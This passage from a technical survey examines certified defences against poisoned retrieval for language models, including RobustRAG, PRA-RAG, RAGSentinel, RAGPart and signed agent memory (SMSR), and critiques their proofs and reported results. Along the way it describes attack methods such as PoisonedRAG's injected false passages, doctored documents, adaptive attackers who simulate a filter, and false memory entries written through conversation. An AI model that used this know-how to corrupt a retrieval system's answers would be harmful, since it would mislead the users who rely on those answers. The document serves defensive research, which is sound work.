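A larger subset gives the model more context but is also more likely to include a corrupted passage. When corrupted passages hold 10% of the sampling weight, this probability rises quickly with subset size.

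| Passages per subset (s) | Clean subsets | Rounds needed for a failure bound of 1% (α = 1/2) | Lead needed under the bagging condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 15 | 20 points |
| 2 | 81% | 24 | 38 points |
| 3 | 73% | 44 | 54 points |
| 4 | 66% | 95 | 69 points |
| 5 | 59% | 282 | 82 points |
| 6 | 53% | 2,330 | 94 points |

With seven passages per subset, most subsets are corrupted and no number of rounds helps. In general, the subset size s can be at most about 0.69/ρ. In the experiments, accuracy generally fell as subsets grew when the attack was at rank 1 or 25. At rank 50, slightly larger subsets sometimes helped because the model received more useful text at almost no extra risk. More rounds improved accuracy at ranks 25 and 50 but made little difference at rank 1.

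Small subsets also limit the usefulness of sampling for questions that need several passages. The Everest and K2 comparison works because many pairs contain both heights. If the answer requires two particular passages, random pairs will rarely include both. Even the two top-ranked passages, which have the largest weights, appear together in fewer than 2% of pairs, so an answer based on both would have almost no support. Sampling therefore suits multi-passage questions when each part of the evidence appears in many sources.

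### A probability in place of a certainty

An answer certified by majority voting over single passages is always safe, whereas the sampling guarantee is only probabilistic. In the worked example, clean pairs fail to form a majority in about 0.17% of draws, so an attacker who can ask the same question a thousand times can expect one or two such draws. The guarantee also requires the system to keep its draws secret until the retrieved list is final. If the system used the same random numbers for every question and an attacker learned them, the attacker could try to place a corrupted passage at the rank that appears in the most subsets.

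A system can avoid random sampling by reading all subsets of a given size. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and one corrupted passage is in exactly nine of them, a count that Tan and colleagues use in their proof. Fifty passages form 1,225 pairs, and reading them all would be too slow for a search engine. A faster option is to choose the subsets by a fixed rule. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random subsamples in bagging with ones chosen by a hash function, which limits how many subsamples each training example can affect. The disjoint groups in RobustRAG limit each passage's effect in the same way.

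Random sampling could also certify the answer itself, which Shen and colleagues do not attempt. An evaluator could take an uncorrupted list, run the model on many random pairs of passages and estimate the share that yields each answer, as Jia and colleagues did with classifiers. If the correct answer led by more than 38 percentage points after allowing for sampling error, rewriting any one passage in place could not change the winner of a vote over all possible pairs. The method would need no assumptions about contradictions, but it would require countable answers and a plain vote instead of the graph. The lead would also be hard to reach if many pairs yielded no answer. If only 45% yielded one, nearly all of those would have to give the correct answer.

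## Bounding the effect of corruption in embedding space

The defences described so far run the language model on many passages or subsets and compare its answers. Two defences from 2026, PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel, compare embeddings instead and run the main model only once. Their proofs bound how much corrupted passages can change a set of vectors, so any conclusion about the answer requires a further argument.

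### A centre that a minority cannot move far

Suppose each passage is a point in space and the honest points lie close together. If a system summarises the evidence by averaging all the points, a single corrupted point can move the average any distance. For example, if four honest points lie at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and one corrupted point lies at (101, 1), the honest points average (1, 1), but all five average (21, 1).

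The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the given points. Here it is about (1.62, 1), still inside the square. Moving the corrupted point out to (1001, 1) shifts the average to (201, 1) but leaves the geometric median where it was. Each point pulls on the median with the same strength at any distance, which caps each point's influence.

In their work on RAGSentinel, Quan and colleagues prove a limit that holds wherever the corrupted points lie. If k' of the k points are corrupted, and k' is less than k/2, the distance between the geometric median and the average of the honest points is at most

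k/(k − 2k') × Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two honest points. In the example this gives 4.7, well above the actual 0.62. With ten points, the multiplier is 1.25 for one corrupted point and 5 for four, and with five there is no limit.

Another robust centre is the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of the points. Any two balls that each contain more than half of the points share at least one of them, and the proof for PRA-RAG depends on this overlap.

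### How PRA-RAG selects a subset

PRA-RAG (Tan et al., *Findings of ACL 2026*) searches combinations of passages for such a ball. By default, it retrieves eight passages and proceeds as follows.

1. It forms every subset of three passages, which gives 56 subsets.
2. It computes an embedding for each passage and joins the three embeddings in each subset end to end, in retrieved order, to make one long vector.
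3. It measures the angle between every two of these vectors.
4. For each subset, it finds the smallest angle within which 28 other subsets lie. Together with the subset itself, these make 29 of the 56, a majority.
5. It selects the subset for which this angle is smallest.
6. It averages the embeddings of the three selected passages, giving more weight to those most similar to the question, and passes the result to the main model.

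The last step requires a model that accepts a vector in place of words. Open-weight models such as Mistral-7B can do this through their own embedding layers. The researchers could send only text to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5-mini, so they used Llama3-8B to compute the embeddings and decode the average back into text.

### The bound on the shift

The theorem bounds the angle between the vector of the subset selected from the clean list and that of the subset selected after an attack. The bound holds when the attacker changes at most k' of the k passages, whatever the corrupted passages contain.

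Let R be an angle large enough that, after any permitted attack, the ball of radius R around the clean choice still contains more than half of the subset vectors. The smallest majority ball for the attacked list then has a radius of at most R. Both balls contain a majority of the same vectors, so they share at least one. Each centre is within R of that shared vector, so the two choices are at most 2R apart.

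PRA-RAG restricts the possible centres to the subset vectors, which can double the radius of the second ball. Tan and colleagues therefore calculate a bound of 3R.

R is the smallest angle at which a ball around the chosen subset holds 50 of the 56 vectors. One corrupted passage belongs to 21 of the 56 subsets, so it can alter at most 21 vectors. Even if all 21 were in the ball and moved out, 29 would remain, which is still a majority of the 56.

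An operator can also apply the same count in reverse, starting from a list that may already be corrupted and bounding its distance from the clean choice. Tan and colleagues seem to have calculated their bound this way, since they report a different one for each attack. The reported values therefore apply to the lists they tested and are not worst cases over all attacks.

The first of two gaps between the theorem and the deployed system is that the theorem applies to the long joined vector, while the model receives a weighted average of its three parts. This average can rotate by a larger angle than the joined vector if a changed passage has more weight than the others.

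Second, PRA-RAG samples 200 subsets when there are more than 200, and Tan and colleagues prove only that the sampled radius is unlikely to exceed the true one. The sampled radius could still be too small, which would make the upper bound on the shift too low. In their tests, the sampled and full results typically differed by less than 3%, but this measurement doesn't prove that the bound holds.

### How many corrupted passages the bound allows

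The counting argument works only if more than half of the subsets are clean. With eight passages in subsets of three, one corrupted passage leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, which is enough. Two corrupted passages leave only 20 clean. The ball would then have to contain 29 + 36 = 65 vectors, more than the 56 that exist, so the theorem gives no useful bound, although PRA-RAG might still work in that case.

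The next table gives the share of clean subsets for other settings.

| Passages k | Subset size s | One corrupted | Two | Three | Four | Largest budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 88% | 75% | 63% | 50% | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 63% | 36% | 18% | 7% | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 75% | 55% | 38% | 25% | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 58% | 32% | 16% | 7% | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 85% | 72% | 60% | 49% | 3 |

For subsets of three, the condition tolerates a corrupted share that approaches 21% as the list grows, compared with 50% for single passages. Tan and colleagues found that larger subsets lowered the calculated bound on the angle, but the bound is then valid for fewer corrupted passages.

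Some of the reported bounds are for settings that do not meet the condition. With four corrupted passages among twenty, 560 of the 1,140 subsets of three are clean, ten short of half. Three corrupted passages among twelve also fail to meet the condition if the subsets had the default size.

### When the selected subset is clean

Bounding the angle does not guarantee that the selected subset contains no corrupted passages. In describing the attacker, Tan and colleagues say that their method needs only most subsets to be clean, even if honest and corrupted passages have very similar embeddings. Their appendix also assumes that most clean subsets lie within some ball and that every subset with a corrupted passage lies outside it by a margin. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the angle and the second is about selecting a clean subset.

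Even then, a small margin may not be enough. Take seven points on a line, with clean ones at −1, −1, 1 and 1 and corrupted ones at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The clean points are a majority and lie within 1 of zero, and all the corrupted points lie further out. But PRA-RAG's rule would select the corrupted point at 1.1, because it has the closest majority around it. The assumption as stated allows this pattern, although real subset vectors share passages and may not fall into it.

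### Results with one corrupted passage in eight

Tan and colleagues tested six models: Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5-mini. They used three question sets and four attacks, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. They describe 20% of the eight retrieved passages as poisoned but round 1.6 down, so each list contained one corrupted passage, the number the theorem covers.

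Their headline result is an attack success rate of 1% with 71% accuracy on MS-MARCO, a set of search questions. In the detailed results for Vicuna-7B under the PoisonedRAG attack, the defense had a 1% attack success rate and 68% accuracy, while ordinary RAG had a 33% attack success rate and 35% accuracy. Across all models, question sets and attacks, the attack success rate with the defense was between 0% and 9%.

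Accuracy was less consistent. On HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from more than one article, Mistral scored 37% under the PoisonedRAG attack. Its clean accuracy is 38% in one table and 49% in another, so a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

When the prompt contained the text of the three selected passages instead of the averaged vector, Mistral's accuracy under attack on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 47%, and the attack's success rate rose from 1% to 9%. Some of the selected subsets probably contained the corrupted passage, and averaging the embeddings seems to have weakened its effect.

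The certified angles under attack are large, ranging from 48° to 134°, and the bound for Vicuna on MS-MARCO is 109°. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so a bound of 109° would allow the attacked vector to be unrelated to the clean one. The low success rate was measured, and the theorem does not explain it.

### Filtering outliers with a second model

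RAGSentinel, which Quan and colleagues released in August 2026, uses geometry to remove individual passages. A separate model, the surrogate encoder, processes the question alone and then with each passage. The passage's shift is the difference between the encoder's internal states in the two cases. Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in this shift that an attacker cannot easily remove by rewording the passage.

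The system keeps only the dimensions that respond strongly to at least one passage, and shortens unusually long shifts so that none dominates. It then subtracts the average shift from each, which removes what the passages have in common because they are about the same topic. The remainders are called residuals.

The system scores each passage using the angle between its residual and the geometric median, and its average distance from its nearest neighbours. It drops passages whose scores exceed a limit that adapts to each question. It then puts the lowest-scoring passages, at most half of the original set, into a single prompt.

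*GuardRAG* (October 2026) filters out suspicious groups of similar passages rather than outliers, because an attacker who inserts several passages often repeats the same claim. Its stated limitations are that a few corrupted passages may form no visible group and that honest passages that agree closely can look coordinated. RAGSentinel instead treats close agreement as a sign of honesty, so it may remove a correct passage that contradicts a widely copied error.

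### What the filtering theorem requires

Under the theorem's conditions, RAGSentinel keeps exactly half of the passages, rounded up, and none of them is corrupted. There are four conditions.

- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are corrupted.
- The honest residuals lie close together, and their average is not too close to zero.
- Every corrupted residual differs in direction from every honest one by at least a fixed amount.
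- This difference is large enough that the adaptive limit stays below the score of the nearest corrupted passage.

The theorem's second condition requires the average of the honest residuals to be longer than 1.25Δ. Subtracting the average makes the ten residuals add up to zero, so with one corrupted passage, the average of the nine honest residuals is one-ninth as long as the corrupted residual. The corrupted residual must therefore be more than eleven times as long as the largest distance between two honest residuals. The honest passages' embeddings would probably not be this close together if a few of those passages were irrelevant.

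One of the paper's own examples fails the conditions. The question asks at what age people can withdraw money from an IRA, an American retirement account, and two corrupted passages give the age as 45. Their scores are 1.84 and 2.44, but an honest list of frequently asked questions scores 1.95. Under the theorem's conditions, every corrupted passage would score higher than every honest one. The filter still removed both corrupted passages, because its limit was 1.11. (The printed scores must use a different scale from the published formula, which cannot exceed 2.)

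With one PoisonedRAG passage among ten, the filter missed the corrupted passage for 5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the question set. The conditions must have failed for those questions, because the filter cannot miss a corrupted passage when they hold. Averaged over the three question sets, the attack success rate was 6% with one corrupted passage, 22% with three and 36% with four, even though honest passages were still the majority.

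The filter's effect on clean accuracy varied between models. On MS-MARCO, Mistral-7B scored 82% with and without it, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86% to 72%.

### Attackers who know the method

Quan and colleagues tested three attackers who know every step of the algorithm. For each question, the attacker generates 50 false passages with PoisonedRAG, simulates the filter and submits the passage most likely to get through. The first attacker picks the passage closest to the honest centre, the second picks the one with the longest shift that the system would not shorten, and the third picks the one that shows up least in the dimensions the system keeps.

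These attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions, compared with 4% to 9% for ordinary PoisonedRAG on the same model. The largest increase was on MS-MARCO, from 5% to 11%.

The attackers supposedly did not know which encoder the defender used, so they simulated it with BGE-M3, a public embedding model. BGE-M3 is also RAGSentinel's default encoder, so if the defender used the default in this test, the attackers had the right encoder and the result is more impressive than the description suggests. But choosing among 50 ready-made passages is a weak attack. Someone with access to the encoder could revise a passage repeatedly until its residual matched those of the honest passages.

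Quan and colleagues assume that attackers lack this access and describe the case where they have it as an open problem. The theorem doesn't include secrecy as an assumption, but its separation condition is hard to believe without it.

Tests based on PoisonedRAG may also overstate how well filters work. The attack's code puts the question in front of each false passage, and a filter could learn to detect that prefix instead of the falsehood. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) compares two other filters on Natural Questions with and without the prefix. TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the corrupted passages with it and 98.0% without it, while RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%. The differences are small for these two filters, but a similar test of RAGSentinel would help show what its encoder detects.

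### From a bounded vector to an unchanged answer

Proving that PRA-RAG's answer stays the same would also require showing that the model responds the same way to every vector within the certified angle.

One way to express this uses the lead of the most probable token. Suppose that this token leads every other by a probability of at least g when the model receives the clean vector, and that turning the vector by one radian (about 57°) can reduce the lead by at most L. An attack that turns the vector by at most d radians then cannot change the token if

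L × d < g.

With a lead of 0.5 and Vicuna's bound of 1.91 radians, L would have to be below 0.26. The condition must hold for every token in the answer and allow for changes in the vector's length, which an angle does not measure. Tan and colleagues give no value for L. Applying randomized smoothing to the vector might give a similar guarantee, but it would require many runs of the model.

Across models, Tan and colleagues' results do not support their argument that a smaller bound on the angle goes with a lower attack success rate. On HotpotQA under PoisonedRAG, the bound was 107° and the attack success rate was 0% for Vicuna, compared with 54° and 9% for Qwen3-8B. The angle also doesn't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a false claim or an injected command, though injected commands are not PRA-RAG's main target.

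For RAGSentinel, the missing condition is that the model answers correctly from every set of honest passages that the filter might leave. A corrupted passage can affect which honest passages remain even if the filter removes it, because it changes the average shift and the dimensions that the system keeps. In another of the paper's examples, a question about which network broadcast a television episode, the best-scoring passage described an educational video about teenage love. The model still answered correctly because other selected passages named the network.

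An evaluator could test this condition as with ReliabilityRAG, by running the model on every set of passages the filter might keep. The filter keeps five of ten passages, so there are 252 possible sets. The system would have to present the passages in a fixed order, such as their search rank, because RAGSentinel normally orders them by score and an attacker can influence the scores.

The number of passages kept also matters, because a defense can exclude every corrupted passage by removing all passages. In one test from *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, with five corrupted passages per question, TrustRAG removed every passage for 84 of the 100 questions. RAGSentinel's theorem rules out this outcome by guaranteeing that half of the passages remain.

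## Where the limit on corrupted passages comes from

The proofs for RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG all depend on k', the number of corrupted passages among the k retrieved. An attacker can add texts to the corpus that the retriever searches, but the retriever's ranking determines how many of those texts reach the model. Justifying a limit on k' therefore requires an argument about both the corpus and the ranking.

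### From added texts to retrieved passages

Let N be the number of corrupted texts that the attacker adds to the corpus for one question. The retriever returns only k passages, so

k' ≤ min(N, k).

If the attacker writes at least k texts that match the question better than any honest text, k' equals k. A large corpus offers little protection, because most of its texts are about something else and would not be retrieved anyway.

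Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* how easily an attacker can reach this maximum. They chose 100 questions from Natural Questions and added five false texts for each to a corpus of 2,681,468 texts. The system also retrieved five passages per question, so N and k were both 5. On average, 96% of the retrieved passages were false, so false texts filled all five places for at least about 80 of the 100 questions. The language model, PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the attack needed no access to the model or the retriever. On HotpotQA, the false texts took every place and the attack succeeded on 99% of the questions. It still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions set when the corpus was a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages.

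If every retrieved passage is false, voting cannot help, but retrieving more passages can if the number of texts the attacker adds, N, is limited. With k = 50 and N = 5, only about 10% of the retrieved passages are corrupted. Ordinary RAG still gave the attacker's answer to 41% of the HotpotQA questions in this setting, but a majority vote would be safe whenever the leading answer was more than five votes ahead among the other 45 passages. Such a lead requires many useful passages, and the attacker can respond by writing more texts. Zou and colleagues found that the attack on long lists grew stronger as N increased.

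*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one poisoned text (N = 1) and reports that it outperforms earlier attacks. Certificates with a budget of one corrupted passage cover this attack.

The value of k' also differs between questions. Zou and colleagues checked 1,000 questions they had not targeted and found that the false texts affected retrieval for only 0.3% of them. A single k' for the whole system is therefore too high for almost every question and may be too low for the few that someone has attacked.

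### Web search, wikis and company stores

Xiang et al. and Shen et al. rely on search engines to keep k' small. The PoisonedRAG experiments do not contradict them, because their retrievers ranked texts only by similarity to the question and ignored the reputation of the source. On a real search engine, an attacker who wants six of the top ten results may need to promote pages on several sites.

This argument is plausible but probably weaker for obscure questions. If only three legitimate pages discuss a small company's finances, an attacker has little competition for the remaining places among the retrieved passages.

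An attacker who edits an article on an open wiki can benefit from the site's good reputation, because the article keeps its high rank. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, though their own attack needs only a handful of texts. A company's internal store has fewer writers, but an employee or someone using a hijacked account can add several documents on one topic, and the retriever may have no measure of reputation. Software agents with a shared memory are even more exposed, because any user can cause them to store new entries.

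### How RAGPart handles doctored documents

One way to reduce k' is to make the retriever harder to manipulate. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, consider an attacker who takes a document unrelated to the question and adds text, the poison, that makes the retriever return the document for that question. A seller might do this to make a product appear in unrelated searches.

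RAGPart relies on the tendency of embedding models to give a piece of a document roughly the same vector as the whole.

1. The system splits every document into f fragments and computes an embedding for each one.
2. It forms every possible combination of c fragments from the same document and averages their embeddings. With f = 5 and c = 3, each document has ten such mixes.
3. It builds one database per combination, so that the first database holds the first mix of every document, and so on.
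4. It searches each database and obtains a separate list of the k best documents.
5. It passes on the k documents that appear on the most lists.

Suppose that the poison is in b of a document's fragments. If a mix contains only one poisoned fragment, the average dilutes it. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore assume that a mix can mislead the retriever only if it contains at least two. The number of such mixes is

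x = C(f, c) − C(f − b, c) − b × C(f − b, c − 1),

where C(f, c) is the number of ways to choose c fragments from f. The second term removes the mixes with no poisoned fragment and the third removes those with exactly one.

In the worst case, the doctored document appears on x lists and pushes the same honest document off all of them. The honest document is then on the other C(f, c) − x lists, so it stays ahead if

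x < C(f, c) / 2.

For five fragments in mixes of three, with two fragments poisoned, x = 10 − 1 − 2 × 3 = 3. For example, if fragments 4 and 5 are poisoned, the only mixes that contain both are (1, 4, 5), (2, 4, 5) and (3, 4, 5). Three is less than five, so the condition holds, and the honest document wins by seven lists to three.

A single poisoned fragment may be enough to mislead the retriever in a simpler design that joins the fragments' text before computing an embedding.

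| Fragments f | Per mix c | Poisoned b | All mixes | Misleading mixes, RAGPart | Misleading mixes, joined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 3 (holds) | 9 (fails) |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 (fails) | 10 (fails) |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 35 | 13 (holds) | 31 (fails) |
| 11 | 3 | 2 | 165 | 9 (holds) | 81 (holds) |

If d documents are doctored, each must mislead fewer than C(f, c) / (d + 1) of the lists. With five fragments in mixes of three, and again two poisoned fragments per document, each doctored document misleads 3 lists. This meets the condition for two doctored documents, where the limit is 10/3, but not for three, where it is 10/4.

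### What the RAGPart condition assumes

The advantage over joined text comes entirely from the assumption that one poisoned fragment per mix does no harm, which has not been proven for embedding models. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to dominate the average with an unusually long vector, but they consider such a vector difficult to create and easy to detect. If the system scaled every fragment's vector to the same length, one fragment in a mix of three could supply at most a third of the sum, but that might still be enough to get an irrelevant document onto the list.

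The derivation also assumes that every database returns the same k documents when there is no attack, but real lists vary. If the last honest document to qualify appears on only two of the ten lists, a doctored document on three lists displaces it, even though three is less than half of ten. The paper acknowledges that majority voting loses its usual guarantee when it selects several documents instead of one. Selecting only one would restore the guarantee, but the system would often miss the document it needed.

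A larger gap concerns false documents that are relevant to the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document claiming that Mount Everest is in Spain. Every fragment of such a document closely matches a question about where Everest is, and the retriever cannot detect that the claim is wrong. They conclude that a system must deal with these documents at the generation stage. PoisonedRAG generates texts of this kind, so there is no reason to expect RAGPart to yield a smaller k' against it.

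The defence worked well against doctored documents in tests. The researchers tested four retrievers on Natural Questions and on FiQA, a set of financial questions, and counted how often each retrieved at least one doctored document. With the Contriever retriever on Natural Questions, the success rate of their most effective attack fell from 91% to 6%. Across all the tests at f = 5 and c = 3, the rate never exceeded 14%. However, the share of questions for which Contriever found at least one relevant document fell from 78% to 54%, and for the ANCE retriever it fell from 55% to 18%. With more fragments, the condition holds for larger amounts of poison, but retrieval gets worse. In one FiQA test with mixes of three, the share of questions with at least one relevant document was 60% with five fragments and 26% with twenty, compared with 74% without the defence.

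RAGMask, the companion method, has no theorem. It retrieves more documents than it needs, then hides a few tokens at a time in each one and measures the change in similarity to the question. If hiding tokens lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold, RAGMask deletes them, because they may be what got the document retrieved. It then ranks the documents again. The threshold matters because an uncorrupted document's similarity may also depend on a few important words. In a test with ten-token masks on FiQA, a strict threshold cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 7%, but also cut the share of questions for which a relevant document was retrieved from 74% to 66%. A lenient threshold kept that share at 74% but let the attack succeed 49% of the time.

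### Signing and sampling an agent's memory

An agent that stores its past conversations has a corpus that grows with use. Sharma designed SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) for this setting and calls it the first defence with a certified bound for poisoned agent memory. *MEMSAD* (2026), which describes a detector of anomalous entries, makes a similar claim to be first.

Signing protects against attackers who write to the database without going through the agent. Whenever the agent stores an entry, a server computes a code from the text, the session number, the time and a secret key. At retrieval, the system ignores every entry without a valid code. An attacker who does not know the key has a negligible chance of forging a code, so k' is zero in this case. In tests on 15 invented company-policy questions, signing reduced the success rate of these attacks from 93–100% to zero.

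Signing does not stop an attacker who is a legitimate user, because the agent signs whatever it stores from that user's session. To defend against these attackers, SMSR retrieves a pool of k signed entries, draws s of them at random without replacement, and has the model answer from that subset. It does this T times. A second model, the judge, labels each response correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns a response with the most common label. Sharma uses k = 20, s = 5 and T = 5.

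A subset is clean with probability

p = C(k − k', s) / C(k, s).

With one corrupted entry among twenty, p is 75%. If a malicious result requires at least three malicious responses out of five, and every subset with the corrupted entry produces one, the probability of a malicious result is at most

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 10.4%.

The draw does not depend on rank, so an attacker gains nothing by placing the entry at the top of the pool. The next table compares the bound with the measured success of attackers who insert entries directly.

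| Honest entries in the pool | Corrupted entries | Subsets with a corrupted entry | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 18 | 2 | 45% | 40.2% | not tested |
| 17 | 3 | 60% | 68.4% | not tested |
| 10 | 1 | 45% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 68% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 80% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote the false entry itself. The entry reached the pool every time, and the attack succeeded in 65.3% of trials without the defence and 5.3% with it.

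### Gaps in the SMSR proof

The proof assumes that an attack needs a majority of malicious responses to succeed, but the algorithm picks the most common of three labels, so two malicious responses can tie with two labelled "neither" if the fifth is correct. Sharma does not specify how to break ties. If ties went to the attacker, two corrupted subsets could be enough, and the bound for one entry among twenty would rise from 10.4% to 37%. Breaking ties against the malicious label would repair the proof. A version of the attack with reworded entries slightly exceeded the bound at all three budgets in the small store, with success rates of 43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2%. Either sampling error or ties could explain each of these results.

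A more serious difficulty is that the paper does not explain how the judge would recognise a malicious response in a live system. In the experiments, every question came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, but a live system has neither. If the judge could reliably recognise malicious responses without them, the system could discard those responses and would not need a vote.

Sampling can also lose correct answers, and the certificate does not cover this. If only one honest entry in twenty contains the right policy, it appears in a quarter of the subsets, just like the corrupted one, so by the same calculation the correct answer would win a majority only about 10% of the time. Sharma reports that the system answered 85% of clean questions correctly with the full defence and 90% without it, so the effect was evidently much smaller in his tests. He appears to have measured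 this on the store of ten entries, where a subset of five includes any given entry half the time.

Sharma also offers a theorem that no filter can give a guarantee by examining only the content of entries, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant and false entry. The proof works for filters that test whether an entry is relevant enough, but the theorem is stated for every content-based filter, and a filter that rejects everything is a counterexample.

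SMSR still needs a limit on the number of corrupted entries. Sharma suggests quotas on how much each user can write, checks for near-duplicates, and signed logs that let an operator remove bad entries later. These controls are sensible, but a person with many accounts can get around a quota, and a log helps only after someone notices the attack.

### What a signature can establish

Signatures can also protect ordinary document collections. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes that government agencies admit a document only if it has a signed record of its source, as software companies do for program components. If every document needs a valid signature and nobody can forge one, outsiders cannot add any corrupted passages.

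Patil extends this to collections in which only some documents have signatures. Under his theorem, the attack success rate is at most the undefended rate multiplied by the share of unsigned documents. If 99% of the PoisonedRAG corpus had signatures, this bound would be about 1%, compared with an undefended rate of 97%. But the attacker needs to add only five texts, and a system that accepts the remaining 1%, about 27,000 unsigned texts, would also accept those five. The theorem is convincing only when the system admits no unsigned documents.

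A signature also proves who wrote a text, not whether it is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes this objection to SMSR, pointing out that a hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory produces forgeries with valid signatures. In Patil's tests, insiders succeeded on 8% to 11% of questions when signature checks were the only defence, the same as with no defence. Adding checks that compare new documents with trusted ones reduced this to zero, but insiders who edited existing documents in place succeeded on 17.5%. The tests used only 500 passages and simulated signatures.

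Provenance may be more useful for limiting the number of corrupted passages, k'. If a system accepts at most u passages from any one author, and the attacker controls v authors, then k' is at most u × v. An operator may find it easier to estimate how many accounts an attacker controls than how many texts those accounts will produce. This bound helps only where accounts are hard to obtain, which is more likely in a company than on an open website.

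### Joining a retrieval guarantee to a generation guarantee

A limit on what the attacker does to the corpus can be combined with a certificate for the answer. Let D be the clean corpus, Pₖ the list that the retriever returns from it for question q, and B(D, N) the set of corpora that an attacker can produce by adding or changing N texts. As before, A(Pₖ, k') is the set of lists that the certificate covers. The two guarantees fit together if

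Retrieve(q, D') ∈ A(Pₖ, k') for every D' in B(D, N).

If the defended system is τ-robust for budget k', its answer then scores at least τ after every permitted attack on the corpus.

The certificate applies only if few retrieved passages are corrupted and the honest passages left on the list are the ones it assumes. If the retriever scores each text separately, adding N texts to the corpus amounts to injecting k' ≤ min(N, k) passages, so RobustRAG's certificate for three injected passages also covers three texts added to the corpus. If the system splits documents into passages, N must count the passages, since one long document can supply several. Some keyword-based retrievers may not meet the condition on honest passages. They weight words by how common they are in the whole corpus, so added texts can change the order of the honest ones.

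If attackers can edit existing texts, the certificate must cover modified passages. An attacker who spoils the best article on a subject can remove it from the list of retrieved passages, and the next honest passage then takes its place. A limit on passages per author can have the same effect. If a hijacked account already has honest passages on the list, its new passages may replace those instead of the lowest-ranked ones.

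Adding RAGPart would change the clean list, so an evaluator would have to recompute the answer certificate from the documents RAGPart returns. If RAGPart's assumptions held, doctored documents on other subjects would no longer count towards k', but false documents about the question still would, so the combined guarantee would still need a limit on how many of these an attacker can add.

The retrieval condition may fail with probability at most δ₁, and when it holds, the answer certificate may fail with probability at most δ₂. The whole system then fails with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂. Both limits must hold for every permitted attack, so the measured success rate of one attack, such as the 6% for RAGPart with Contriever, cannot serve as δ₁.

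## What the guarantees cost and how they compare with measured attacks

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG change how the model reads the retrieved passages, which can make its answers worse even when no passage is corrupted. The certificate is worth that loss only if it guarantees better answers than the model could give from memory, and if less demanding defences without a proof are not good enough.

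### Accuracy without an attack

Xiang and colleagues compared ordinary RAG with the two versions of RobustRAG that write free text. One version adds up token probabilities across passages. The other collects words and short phrases from the isolated answers, keeps those that occur often enough, and has the model answer from them without seeing any passage. The table gives clean accuracy in percent for the questions and a score out of 100 for the biographies.

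| Model | Test | Ordinary RAG | Keywords | Token by token (η = 1 for biographies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | RealtimeQA | 69 | 71 | 62 |
| Llama-2 | RealtimeQA | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 | RealtimeQA | 65.4 | 56.4 | not tested |
| Llama-2 | Natural Questions | 57 | 56 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 58.8 | 54.2 | not tested |
| Mistral | Biographies | 78.4 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama-2 | Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 70.6 |
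| GPT-3.5 | Biographies | 76.6 | 59.4 | not tested |

With the two open-weight models, the keyword version loses almost no accuracy on short questions, and Mistral's gain of two points amounts to two questions out of 100. GPT-3.5 loses nine points on RealtimeQA. On biographies, the keyword version loses 10 to 17 points with every model.

Other researchers measured larger losses. When Shen and colleagues ran the keyword version with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 66.6% to 60.4% and the biography score fell from 81 to 61.2. With Mistral on RealtimeQA, they measured a drop from 64% to 56%, whereas the original test had found a small gain. For the same model and dataset, *Through the Stealth Lens* reports a drop from 72% to 56%.

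Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Xiang and colleagues accept any response that contains the reference answer, so a response that lists two candidates can count as correct. *Through the Stealth Lens* also requires that the response not contain the attacker's chosen answer, and Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each response. For short questions, it is safer to expect a loss of several points than the near-zero loss in the original tests.

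### What isolation and counting discard

Some of the loss comes from reading passages one at a time. One search snippet may say that "the champion" retired on Sunday, while the champion's name appears only in another. A model given just one of these snippets may abstain or guess, even if it could answer with both.

The keyword version loses more. It sorts the surviving keywords alphabetically before showing them to the model, so the model receives the right names and dates without the sentences that connected them. For biographies, full answers produced too many keywords to certify, so Xiang and colleagues had the model list short phrases and kept only those longer than two words, which would exclude a phrase such as "Nobel Prize". Part of the loss on biographies therefore comes from making certification feasible.

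The counting threshold also removes detail. In a biography, a phrase must appear in four isolated answers, or in 40% of them if that is fewer. If eight of ten web pages yield answers and only two of those give the person's birthplace, the threshold removes it. A lower threshold would keep the birthplace but would also let in more of an attacker's text. No setting avoids this conflict, because a true fact found in only one honest passage has the same count as a lie from one corrupted passage.

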